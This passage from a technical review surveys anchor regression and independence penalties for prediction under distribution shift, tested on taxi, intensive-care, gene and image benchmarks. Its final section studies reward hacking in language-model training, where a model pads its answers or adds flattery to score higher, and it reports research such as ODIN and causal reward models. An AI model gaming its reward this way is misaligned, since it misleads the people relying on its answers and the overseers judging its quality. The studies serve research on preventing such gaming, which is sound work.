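The tail average changes the shape of the protected set only if the distribution of training shifts is not elliptical. Londschien shows that for normal or other elliptical shifts, using a smaller α is the same as multiplying γ by a constant. With normal shifts and α = 0.1, the constant is about 4.4. A smaller α also only rescales γ if the anchor moves the data along a single line, as in the original worked example, so α would add nothing there.

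In these cases the tail average only adds sampling noise, but not much at moderate α. In Londschien's normal model with γ = 1, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance of the slope from 0.56/n to 0.87/n. Most of this increase comes from the stronger protection, because ordinary anchor regression with γ = 4.4 gives the same slope with a variance of 0.86/n. At α = 0.01 and the same effective penalty, the variance is 0.95/n.

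Small environments cause more trouble because their mean residuals are noisy, so the worst tail may consist of environments that are there by chance. In three simulated examples with 500 repetitions each, including the two-group example, a smaller α lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the test risk when there were at least 1,000 observations. With fewer than 1,000, a smaller α sometimes raised the risk in one example, which had ten observations per environment.

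The intercept also needs care. In ordinary anchor regression, centring the data first gives the same result as including a constant among both the predictors and the anchors, but the results can differ when α is below 1. For example, if there are no predictors and Y is 0 in three quarters of the data and 1 in the rest, centring gives an intercept of 1/4. Including a constant gives 1/2 at α = 1/4, because the worst group then determines the fit.

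### A test on New York taxi fares

Londschien tests the method on yellow taxi trips in New York City, predicting the logarithm of the total amount paid from variables that include the trip's distance, duration, hour, weekday and payment type. The anchor is the pickup zone. The training data are 6,033,360 trips from 261 zones in July 2019, and the test data are 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

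The comparison covers a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. Londschien computes the risk in each zone and plots the average over the worst 10% of zones against the average over all zones. For all three models, lowering α and γ together reduces the risk in the worst zones while keeping the overall risk similar. The paper shows this gain as curves but does not give its size.

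The neural network is trained on small batches, each with 32 trips from every zone. Without a correction, the effective penalty could not exceed about 32, even though a typical zone has thousands of trips. Londschien therefore subtracts the estimated excess from the squared mean residuals.

These results come from one data set and one test month. The curves compare settings by their risk on the test data, so they show which combinations of risks are achievable but not whether an analyst could have picked a good α and γ in July 2019. The shift from July to April may not resemble the differences between pickup zones. The theorem covers only linear models, so the results for trees and the neural network are purely empirical.

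### Setting γ from an expected shift

An analyst who knows roughly how large future shifts will be can set γ directly, as the squared ratio of the future shift to the typical training shift. If average blood pressure has a standard deviation of 5 units across the training hospitals, and the analyst expects future hospitals to differ from the overall mean by up to 10 units, then γ = (10/5)² = 4.

In the worked example, the best γ for a known shift t is t², and setting γ too low can raise the risk more than setting it too high. If the analyst sets γ = 1 and the shift is 4, the risk is 5.6 higher than with γ = 16. If the analyst sets γ = 16 and the shift is only 1, the risk is 0.9 higher than with γ = 1. The excess risk from too much protection is at most the difference in risk between the causal slope and the best slope, but the excess risk from too little keeps growing with the shift. An analyst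 who is unsure of the shift should therefore choose a γ somewhat above the best guess, unless large shifts are very unlikely.

This rule fails if the shift is in a direction along which the training environments do not differ. When the environments are small, the analyst also has to raise γ to reach the intended effective value.

### Holding out whole environments

An analyst who doesn't know how large a shift to expect can fit the model with several values of γ and compare the errors on held-out data. Holding out randomly chosen records does not work, because they have the same distribution as the training data, so in large samples γ = 1 (least squares) gives the lowest error.

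Holding out whole hospitals or years is better, but choosing γ by the average error over them still gives little protection. If the held-out environments resemble the rest, their average squared shift is about the same as in training, so the best γ is again close to 1. The analyst has to score each γ by its error in the worst environments instead. With normal shifts and equal noise everywhere, minimising the average error over the worst tenth of environments gives a γ of about 4.4, by the same constant as above.

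This requires many environments. With 20 hospitals, the worst tenth is only two hospitals, whose errors may be large just because their outcomes are noisy. With two environments, leaving one out removes all variation in the anchor. The method also cannot show what happens under shifts larger than any in the data. The analyst can partly imitate such shifts by training on typical environments and testing on extreme ones, or by training on early years and testing on later ones. With any split, the analyst needs further environments, not used to train or choose the model, to estimate its error fairly.

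### The PULSE rule

Jakobsen and Peters propose a rule that uses a hypothesis test instead of a held-out environment. PULSE (the p-uncorrelated least squares estimator) selects the coefficients with the lowest training error among those for which a test does not reject zero correlation between the residual and the anchors. The analyst sets the rejection level in advance, for example at 0.05.

The test statistic is

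T = n · ‖P_A R‖² / ‖R‖²

which is the sample size times the share of the residual's squared length that the anchors explain. The test rejects if T exceeds the corresponding quantile of a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are anchors. For one anchor and a level of 0.05, the limit is 3.84.

The set of accepted coefficients need not be convex, but Jakobsen and Peters prove that the problem still has a unique solution under mild conditions, as long as some penalised fit passes the test. That solution is an anchor regression estimate (or K-class estimate) with γ chosen from the data. The algorithm starts from least squares and uses a binary search to find the smallest penalty at which the test no longer rejects.

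In the worked example, putting the population values into the test shows roughly what PULSE would choose:

| Sample size | Slope | Equivalent γ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 44 |

The size of the future shift does not affect PULSE's choice of penalty. With more data, the test detects smaller correlations, so PULSE moves towards the causal slope. That suits its main purpose, since Jakobsen and Peters prove that it converges to the causal coefficient when the instruments are valid and sufficient in number. But the causal slope is too cautious for prediction under shifts of size 1 or 2. The worst-case theorem for K-class estimators does not cover PULSE's choice either, because it assumes a penalty fixed in advance.

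PULSE has the opposite problem when the data contain little information. If A moves X by only 0.1 in the worked example, the least-squares slope is almost 2, twice the causal one. With 1,000 observations, the test would reject that slope in fewer than half of samples. In the rest, PULSE returns the least-squares slope, whose risk at t = 4 is almost 19. So a failure to reject may mean only that the sample was too small, or the instrument too weak, to reveal the dependence.

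Jakobsen and Peters see this drift towards least squares as an advantage for estimating coefficients, because it avoids the extreme estimates of two-stage least squares. In several of their simulations with weak instruments, PULSE has a lower mean squared error than two-stage least squares and the Fuller estimators, which are a standard choice in that setting. But a lower error in the coefficient does not guarantee protection against a large shift.

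The test may also reject every coefficient vector, and the software then issues a warning. This can happen when there are more anchors than predictors, for instance if one anchor affects Y directly. The warning is useful to someone estimating a causal effect. A forecaster can still use anchor regression but has to choose γ another way.

### Choosing λ for HSIC-X-pen

Saengkyongam and colleagues adapt the same rule to HSIC-X-pen. The weight λ multiplies the predictive loss, so a large λ means little protection. They fit the model for several values of λ, test each time whether the residual is independent of Z, and keep the largest λ for which the test does not reject independence.

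The test now checks for any form of dependence, so low power is a greater concern. It can miss a difference in spread that would cause large errors after a shift, especially if few records have the values of Z at which the spread is large. The theorem guaranteeing constant risk requires exact independence in the population, which a failure to reject does not establish. Fitting and testing on the same data makes rejections even rarer, so it is safer to test on a separate part of the sample.

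The PULSE algorithm finds the exact solution for each penalty, but HSIC-X-pen may stop at a local minimum. A rejection at some λ could therefore result from a poor fit rather than from a problem with the instrument or the model.

A simple first check is to run the test on the residuals of the ordinary predictive fit. If the test does not reject, every λ may well pass, in which case the rule adds no protection.

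## How well do these penalties work on real data?

Independence penalties have given modest gains on real data, mostly when the test cases differ strongly from the training cases. Large comparisons of related penalties on images have found no clear advantage over ordinary training. These results call for some caution because the tests measure different things and several used the test data to help choose the penalty strength.

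### Gene activity and bike rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues try anchor regression on two data sets. The first, from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, records the activity of 12,948 genes in 11,688 samples from 714 donors. In each of 13 tissues, they predict one gene's activity from all the others and rank those genes by coefficient size. They count how many of the top-ranked genes, up to 20, also rank at the top in a different tissue, and average the counts over 200 randomly chosen target genes.

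Anchor regression's gene rankings carry over to other tissues better than those from a lasso fitted after partialling out the anchors. The anchors are the donor's sex, the genotyping platform, and computed factors that summarise genetic background and other unwanted variation. Anchor regression ranks each gene by its smallest coefficient over all γ between 0 and 1, so a gene ranks high only if it matters throughout that range.

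A ranking can replicate even when predictions are poor. A lasso fitted in one tissue explains 37% of the variance, on average, in new samples from that tissue, but in another tissue it does slightly worse than predicting the mean. The range of γ stops at 1, which is least squares, so the main ranking uses none of the protection that comes from larger values.

The second data set is closer to the prediction problem. It contains 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The predictors are temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor is the date, so each day is an environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues divide the two years into five consecutive blocks, train on four and test on the fifth, and compute the average squared error for each test day.

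Anchor regression beats least squares on the difficult days. At the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best γ is about 2 and gives an error 10% lower than that of least squares. At the 5% quantile, the best γ is about 0.35. If the data were normal, these values would be 2.7 and 0.004 under the quantile interpretation given earlier. The best γ is larger for worse days, as the theory predicts, but its values differ from the formula's, especially at the 5% quantile.

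The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the γ that performs best on the test blocks. With only one parameter to choose, the bias is probably small.

### Intensive care in nine databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of anchor regression so far. It combines nine databases from three continents, covering about 400,000 patients.

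| Database | Source | Years | Patient stays | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-III (part) | Boston | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | Training and testing |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | Training and testing |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | Training and testing |
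| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | Training and testing |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | Testing only |
| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | Testing only |
| Zigong | Patients with suspected infection in Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | Testing only |

The models predict two laboratory values, the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead. They also predict two events, circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Each model uses 100 to 200 predictors computed from a patient's recent vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.

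The database label is the anchor. To test on each of the first six databases, Londschien and colleagues train on the other five. To test on the last three, which they judged in advance to be the most unusual, they train on all six. The average log creatinine level at the children's hospital, for example, is about one standard deviation below the average in the adult databases.

**Anchor boosting.** The study compares linear anchor regression with a nonlinear version, anchor boosting. Boosting builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If f is the current prediction, anchor boosting uses the loss

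½‖Y − f‖² + ½(γ − 1)‖Π_A(Y − f)‖²

and fits the next tree to its negative gradient,

(Y − f) + (γ − 1)·Π_A(Y − f)

When the anchors are database labels, the second term is γ − 1 times the mean residual in the record's database. If γ = 5 and the predictions for one database are too low by 0.2 on average, the term adds 0.8 to the next tree's target for every record from that database.

After choosing the tree's splits, the algorithm sets all the leaf values together by solving a quadratic problem. This is necessary because raising the prediction in one leaf changes the mean residual of every database with records there, which changes the best values for the other leaves. An earlier version without this step needed very small updates and still diverged when γ was 50 or more.

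For events, anchor boosting uses score residuals like those of Kook and colleagues. It uses a probit model because the penalised logistic loss isn't convex. Trees predict a constant outside the range of the training data, so their predictions stay within familiar values when X moves far from that range. The worst-case theorem doesn't cover anchor boosting at finite γ.

For creatinine, the penalty lowers the mean squared error of anchor boosting by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the children's hospital data. Linear anchor regression improves by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and the children's hospital data. For kidney injury, Londschien and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events. Anchor boosting raises it by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital data. For lactate and circulatory failure, the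 penalty helps on some databases, often the three unusual ones.

Lowering the error by only 1% can help as much as doubling a hospital's local data set. Londschien and colleagues calculate how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model on its own. For boosting on MIMIC-III, and for the linear model on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, matching the best penalised model would take about twice as many patients as matching the unpenalised one.

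The paper concludes that the gains are largest for the most dissimilar databases, but this depends partly on how the gain is measured. The children's hospital has the largest reduction in error but a relatively small gain when measured in patients. Fewer than 100 local patients there are enough to match the external model for creatinine, with or without the penalty.

The reported gains come from curves that show the test error at each γ. A hospital without local data couldn't use such a curve to choose γ. Leaving out one training database at a time and minimising the average error on the left-out databases usually gives a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for the six training databases but too small for the three unusual ones. Minimising the error on the worst database instead doesn't solve the problem, because some databases are harder to predict and the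 errors differ far more between databases than between values of γ.

Setting γ from an expected shift is also difficult, because the best γ for the linear models depends on the rest of the fitting procedure as well as on the shift. These models include a lasso or ridge penalty, and making it ten times stronger reduces the best γ by a factor of about ten. Nobody has explained this pattern, and the boosted models show no clear sign of it.

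The choice of anchor matters less than the theory suggests. Londschien and colleagues also try combinations of the database with the year, ward, insurance and admission type, as well as patient identifiers and diagnosis codes. For lactate, every choice can improve the linear model on SICdb, NWICU and the children's hospital. The improvement with diagnosis codes is surprising because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, so they are not exogenous. These results are encouraging for users without an exogenous anchor, and they suggest that some of the benefit does not come from the source described in the theorem.

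### How many local patients are enough?

Once a hospital has some local data, it can adapt the external model. For the linear version, Londschien and colleagues fit the local data with a penalty on the distance from the external coefficients. For the boosted version, they keep the trees' splits and update the leaf values, which needs fewer patients than learning new splits. They repeat this with local samples of increasing size, starting from 25 patients, and take the median over 20 random draws.

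The best strategy depends on the number of local patients. With very few, the external model does best unchanged. With more, the adapted model does better. With enough, a model trained only on local patients does as well as the adapted model, and the external data add nothing.

For five of the six training databases (all except SICdb), the external data are about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stop helping once the hospital has data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. For lactate and creatinine in the children's hospital, they are only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A small general hospital could therefore benefit greatly from a robust external model, but a children's hospital would do better to start collecting its own data.

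Training a larger model on more data is an alternative to using a penalty. Londschien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Burger and colleagues, who trained a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) on intensive-care data and also found that it performed as well in a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients. In that study, quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

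### Does full independence help on single-cell data?

The methods in the tests described so far penalise only linear dependence on the anchor. Holovchak and colleagues compare methods that use full independence with one that uses only moment restrictions, on data from the single-cell CRISPR experiment described earlier. The task is again to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. Besides untreated cells, the training data here include nine environments, each with an intervention on one of the predictor genes. The environment label is the instrument.

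The test data come from interventions on other genes. Out of more than 400 such environments, Holovchak and colleagues select the 50 whose distributions differ most from the training data. The table shows quantiles of the mean squared error over these 50 environments, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | 25% | Median | 75% | 95% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional instrumental variables | 0.153 | 0.245 | 0.385 | 0.683 | 0.697 |
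| HSIC-X | 0.157 | 0.270 | 0.420 | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| DeepGMM | 0.193 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.496 | 0.530 |
| Engression | 0.525 | 0.630 | 0.771 | 1.080 | 1.101 |

The first method is the paper's own, described earlier. Engression fits the whole distribution of Y given X and ignores the instrument. It does much worse than the three instrument-based methods. However, two other instrument-based methods, which use control functions, have median errors above 7.

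These results don't support the claim that full independence improves worst-case prediction. DeepGMM relies only on moment restrictions, yet its error in the worst environment is 30% lower than that of HSIC-X. HSIC-X is more accurate than DeepGMM in the easier environments, where robustness matters least. The distributional method has lower errors than HSIC-X at every quantile, but it is also less accurate than DeepGMM in the harder environments.

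The comparison does not refute the theory either, because every test environment is a new intervention and the theorem on constant risk does not cover new values of the instrument. An intervention on an unobserved gene can also affect the response without passing through the nine predictors. Most of the rival methods ran with default settings, and there was only one response gene. The comparison also left out HSIC-X-pen, the version meant for prediction under shifts.

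Independence seems to make the fitted function more stable. Holovchak and colleagues refit each method nine times, leaving out one intervention each time, and add up the squared differences between the resulting predictions. The total is 0.5 for the distributional method, 1.0 for HSIC-X, 5.3 for DeepGMM and 20.6 for engression. The researchers treat stability as indirect evidence that a method has found the causal function. But a predictor that always gives the same number would be perfectly stable. DeepGMM also has the lowest errors in the hardest environments, although it is less stable than the distributional method and HSIC-X.

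### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

The best-known sceptical result is on image data and comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). The paper introduced DomainBed, a shared framework for testing methods that try to predict well in unseen domains (called environments in this report). DomainBed has seven data sets, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. The researcher trains a model on all the domains but one and tests it on the one left out.

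Earlier papers had compared their methods under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same networks and the same tuning budget. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, then did about as well as the best of the other methods, which included IRM, V-REx and several penalties that match feature distributions. None of these methods beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than about one percentage point.

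The results depend heavily on how the researcher chooses the settings. On Colored MNIST, IRM averages about 68% accuracy and plain training about 58% when the settings are chosen with data from the test domain. When only the training domains are available, both get about 52%. Choosing γ in the intensive-care study presents the same difficulty.

DomainBed did not test anchor regression or a penalty on HSIC between the residual and the environment, so it gives no direct evidence about them. But comparisons on medical data have been discouraging too. Londschien and colleagues cite two in which specialized methods often fail to beat simple ones. Guo and colleagues (2022) studied changes over time, and Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) studied intensive-care units.

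Scores on the DomainBed data sets have since risen a lot, but better pretrained models may account for much of the gain. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak et al., 2025) divides the test images by how closely the pretrained model already matches each image with the name of its class. Recent methods do very well on the images with a close match, but every method the paper evaluates struggles on the others. The higher scores therefore don't show that researchers have found a better penalty.

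### Do causal predictors generalise better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024) test a more basic assumption in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*. They collect 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they train one predictor on the features that plausibly have a causal influence on the outcome and another on all the features, then test both in a domain not used in training.

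The predictor that uses all the features is more accurate than the causal predictor in every task, in both the old and new domains. The causal predictor's accuracy also drops at least as much between the two domains. Several causal methods for domain generalisation, including some with invariance penalties, do no better than standard methods trained on the same causal features.

This is strong evidence against dropping non-causal features as a routine precaution. It is weaker evidence against the theory of independence penalties, which doesn't imply that causal predictors always do better. In the earlier examples, least squares beats the causal function under small shifts, and the most accurate invariant predictor can beat the causal function however far Z shifts.

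A penalty also differs from feature selection. Anchor regression keeps every predictor and reduces a feature's weight only to the extent that doing so makes the errors more even across environments, so the penalty does not remove a non-causal feature that is reliable everywhere. But one motive for using penalties is the belief that non-causal relationships usually change enough between real domains to do harm. The result does count against this belief, since the relationships apparently did not change that much in these 16 tasks.

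### Benchmarks without a shift that rewards invariance

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) reply to the sceptics in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argue that many popular benchmarks can't show the value of removing an unstable feature, because the feature's relationship with the label never changes enough to hurt a model that relies on it.

They also propose a way to recognise such benchmarks. In many of them, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain, and a plot of one accuracy against the other is close to a straight line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds strongly, a penalty that lowers training accuracy will tend to lower test accuracy too.

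The worked example shows the same effect. For any test shift smaller than 1.48, least squares, anchor regression with γ = 5 and the causal slope rank in the same order as on the training data, so least squares would do best on a benchmark limited to such shifts. At a shift of 4, the order reverses.

A penalty could therefore fail on a benchmark and still be useful elsewhere, but this isn't evidence that harmful shifts are common. Nastl and Hardt's tasks use real differences between populations, which are the kind of shift many users face. If plain training handles most of these shifts well, a penalty mainly protects against unusual ones, and its value depends on how likely they are and how much harm they do.

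### Light sensors and blood pressure

Researchers can avoid this problem by building an apparatus in which they control the shift. One such apparatus, the light tunnel, is a small optical laboratory with a coloured light source, polarising filters and light sensors. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), it measures 41 variables, 32 of which the experimenter can change, and its causal structure is known. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) also uses the light tunnel, with two training environments and one test environment.

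*Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment on the light tunnel and one on a medical application. The setting is anti-causal, meaning that Y causes X, as a patient's condition causes the readings on a monitor. The paper assumes that the environment shifts X but does not affect Y. The slides for its presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 summarise both experiments.

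Their first method, mean-based invariant regularisation (MIR), minimises

E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] + γ · bᵀVar(K)b

where K contains the mean of X in each environment. The penalty is large if the average prediction varies between environments. This looks different from a penalty on the residual, but under their assumptions it is nearly the same. The mean of Y doesn't vary, so any difference in the mean residual must come from the prediction. If all environments are labelled and equally large, MIR with weight γ matches anchor regression with penalty γ + 1 in large samples.

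MIR's advantage is that its penalty doesn't involve Y, so an analyst with outcomes from only three hospitals can still use the predictors from a hundred others to learn how X varies. But this relies on a strong assumption, which fails if a disease is more common in some hospitals than in others.

In the light tunnel experiment, the task is to predict the brightness of one colour from the readings of six light sensors. The six environments differ in the average brightness of a second colour. The researchers repeat the experiment for all six pairs of colours. Each time, they hold out one environment at a time and provide outcomes for three to five of the other five. They choose γ by leaving out training environments in turn.

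MIR's error is lower than or similar to that of pooled ridge regression, anchor regression and group DRO in every setting. Its advantage is largest when only three environments have outcomes, where the extra unlabelled data should help most. The interventions change only the mean of X, so the experiment suits MIR well. The slides also list DRIG as a comparison method, but the preprint does not include it.

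The second experiment predicts stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. It treats each of the 128 patients as a separate environment. A neural network trained on simulated blood flow turns each wave into 140 features, and the methods fit a linear predictor to these features.

Patients have different baselines because of age and arterial stiffness, and these differences could affect Y directly. To avoid this, the researchers subtract each patient's averages from X and Y. The model then predicts changes in stroke volume, so a doctor would still need a calibration measurement to get the absolute value. Subtracting the averages also makes anchor regression's penalty exactly zero, so the researchers leave anchor regression out of the comparison.

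They use a second penalty instead, variance-based invariant regularisation (VIR). If G_e is the covariance matrix of X in environment e and Ḡ is the average of these matrices, the penalty is

γ · bᵀ[average over e of (G_e − Ḡ)²]b

The penalty discourages the model from using features whose variance differs a lot between patients. The researchers hold out one patient at a time and divide the squared error by the variance of that patient's stroke volume.

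VIR has lower errors than pooled ridge regression and group DRO, both on average and for the patients who are hardest to predict. A penalty could achieve this just by shrinking all predictions towards zero, so the researchers also measure how well the predictions follow each patient's ups and downs. The median rank correlation is about 0.8, similar to that of ridge regression. VIR clearly improves further when the researchers set γ with data from the test patient, so *Anti-causal domain generalization* describes the choice of γ as an open problem.

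### Where gains have appeared

Most of the gains have come from test cases well outside the usual range of the training data. Examples are the most difficult days for bike rentals, the children's hospital, the patients with the most unusual blood-pressure waves, and the taxi fares during the pandemic. When the new environment resembles the old ones, plain training is usually as good or better.

The penalty also has to detect how the environments differ. A penalty on mean residuals cannot help with the stroke-volume data, where only the variances differ. But a penalty that detects more kinds of difference is not necessarily better, as HSIC-X shows on the single-cell data. Before choosing a method, an analyst can check whether the training environments differ in mean and variance.

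These penalties are most useful when local data are scarce. In intensive care, data from a few thousand local patients can improve predictions more than the penalty does, and in an unusual hospital even 100 patients can be enough to do so. An analyst who can collect outcomes in the new environment should usually do that before trying a penalty.

Finally, users have to choose the penalty strength, γ, without seeing the test data. The results for bike rentals, intensive care and taxi fares show what a well-chosen γ could achieve. The light-tunnel and stroke-volume results are more convincing in this respect, because the main methods choose γ from the training environments alone. Both datasets have many observations per environment, though, and the stroke-volume data have over a hundred training environments, far more than most users have.

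## Can independence penalties make language models' reward models more reliable?

Independence penalties can make a reward model depend less on a known irrelevant attribute, but the worst-case guarantees from the instrument setting do not carry over. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of human judges. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In earlier examples the distribution shift came from outside, such as from a new hospital. Here, training the language model causes the shift by moving its answers towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. If that is length or flattery, the scores rise but the answers don't improve, which researchers call reward hacking.

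### The preference loss and the added term

Let x be a prompt, y_w the answer that a person preferred and y_l the rejected one. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and the usual training loss is

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). In this model, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. The independence penalty adds

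λ · D(r(x, y), Z)

where Z is an unwanted attribute, such as the number of words, and a larger λ means a stronger penalty. D here measures the dependence between Z and the reward itself, not a residual.

Developers then train the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term charges for moving away from the starting model π_ref. It limits reward hacking, but a large β also limits improvement.

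### ODIN and the correlation with length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, penalised the correlation between reward and length. Their network has two outputs, a quality reward r_Q and a length reward r_L. The preference loss uses the sum of the two, and the main penalty is

|Corr(r_Q, length)| − Corr(r_L, length)

This pushes information about length into r_L, which the developers discard before training the language model. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights orthogonal.

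On a set of human-rated conversations, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length falls from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer falls only from 70.1% to 69.2%, but the overall figure hides two larger changes:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Rejected answer is longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

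These accuracies imply that ODIN still gives the higher reward to the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the human raters. This is possible because the correlation covers answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, with rewards of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between reward and length is exactly zero, but the longer answer to each prompt gets the higher reward. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the preference loss, so a network can use such shifts to satisfy a penalty computed across prompts. The language model can still get higher rewards by writing longer answers to each prompt.

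ODIN improved the trained language models. Chen and colleagues compared models that wrote answers of similar length, and both GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred the models trained with ODIN. ODIN also worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty per word from the reward.

### How the causal reward model compares groups

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, extend the idea from correlation to full independence and from length to other attributes. They want counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's reward would stay the same if the attribute Z had been different and everything Z does not affect had stayed as it was. Checking this directly requires pairs of answers that differ only in Z, which are hard to obtain. They therefore penalise dependence between reward and Z:

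1. Sort the answers into M bins by the attribute, for example into 10, 20 or 30 ranges of length.
2. Collect the rewards in each bin.
3. Compute the kernel distance MMD between the reward distributions of every pair of bins.
4. Add λ times the sum of these distances to the preference loss.

With 30 bins, there are 435 pairs of bins to compare. The length experiment uses batches of 128 answer pairs, so each bin has fewer than nine answers on average, which makes the distances between bins noisy. The paper's text describes a penalty on the network's internal representation, but the published objective applies it to the reward.

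This unconditional version discourages reward differences between bins even when they are correct because one bin contains more preferred answers. Matching features across hospitals had the same problem when disease frequencies differed. A conditional version allows such differences by computing the penalty separately for preferred and rejected answers.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

In the sycophancy test, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model using each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. That share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

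The measure exaggerates the improvement, because a prompt no longer counts once any of its 50 answers omits the phrase. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The prompt template also has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing with the user is accurate. The experiment therefore tests whether the penalty weakens a planted association, not whether the model stops agreeing with users who are wrong.

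Wang and colleagues trained 60 language models with different bins, penalty strengths and values of β, and compared them with 56 models trained on ordinary rewards, most of which included a deduction for length. At a given answer length, the models trained with the independence penalty generally won more comparisons against the starting model than the others did. The paper plots this gain but gives no single number for it. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

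**Concepts in reviews.** The third experiment uses reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, filtered so that every positive review is linked to one concept, such as food. The bias score measures how far mentioning a concept moves predictions towards "positive" or "negative", and zero is best. For each data set, the table shows the absolute value of the bias score and the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, both averaged over three concepts.

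| Data set | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty always gives the lowest average bias, but its accuracy on IMDB is not far above chance, so neither version is safer in general.

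In the demographic discrimination test, the bins are 60 combinations of age, gender and race. The test measures how much these attributes change yes/no decisions, such as whether to give a patient priority for a transplant. The average effect falls from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when only a name signals gender, the conditional penalty raises the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

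### When independence over-corrects

Length can be a sign of quality without affecting it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable U that raises both content quality C and length L. People's ratings depend only on C, but the reward model's inputs are L and a noisy measure of C. Least squares gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length helps predict the quality that the noisy measure misses. A language model could then raise its reward just by padding its answers.

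Setting that weight to zero is different from making the reward independent of length. Take a version of this model in which U and all the noise terms are standard normal:

C = U + ε_C

L = U + ε_L

Ĉ = C + ε_M

Y = 2C + ε_Y

Ĉ is the noisy measure and Y is the rating. The table gives the best linear reward of each type and its risk before and after a language model adds 3 units of padding without changing the content.

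| Reward | Weight on Ĉ | Weight on L | Risk before | Risk after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.20 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 4.84 |
| No weight on length | 1.33 | 0 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Independent of length | 1.20 | −0.60 | 5.40 | 8.64 |

Because good answers tend to be longer here, a reward can be independent of length only if it penalises length directly. Such a reward is the least accurate of the three before the shift and becomes even less accurate afterwards. It would stop a language model from padding its answers but encourage the model to shorten them instead.

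Wang and colleagues call independence necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. It isn't necessary in this example, because the reward with no weight on length is invariant to padding but still correlated with length. Their argument holds only if nothing else links length to the parts of the answer that length does not affect.

Over-correction also occurs in practice. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classifiers when actors' names correlate with the label. Every penalty strength tested reduces reliance on the names, but the strongest reverses their effect on positive examples instead of removing it.

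### Do the instrument guarantees carry over?

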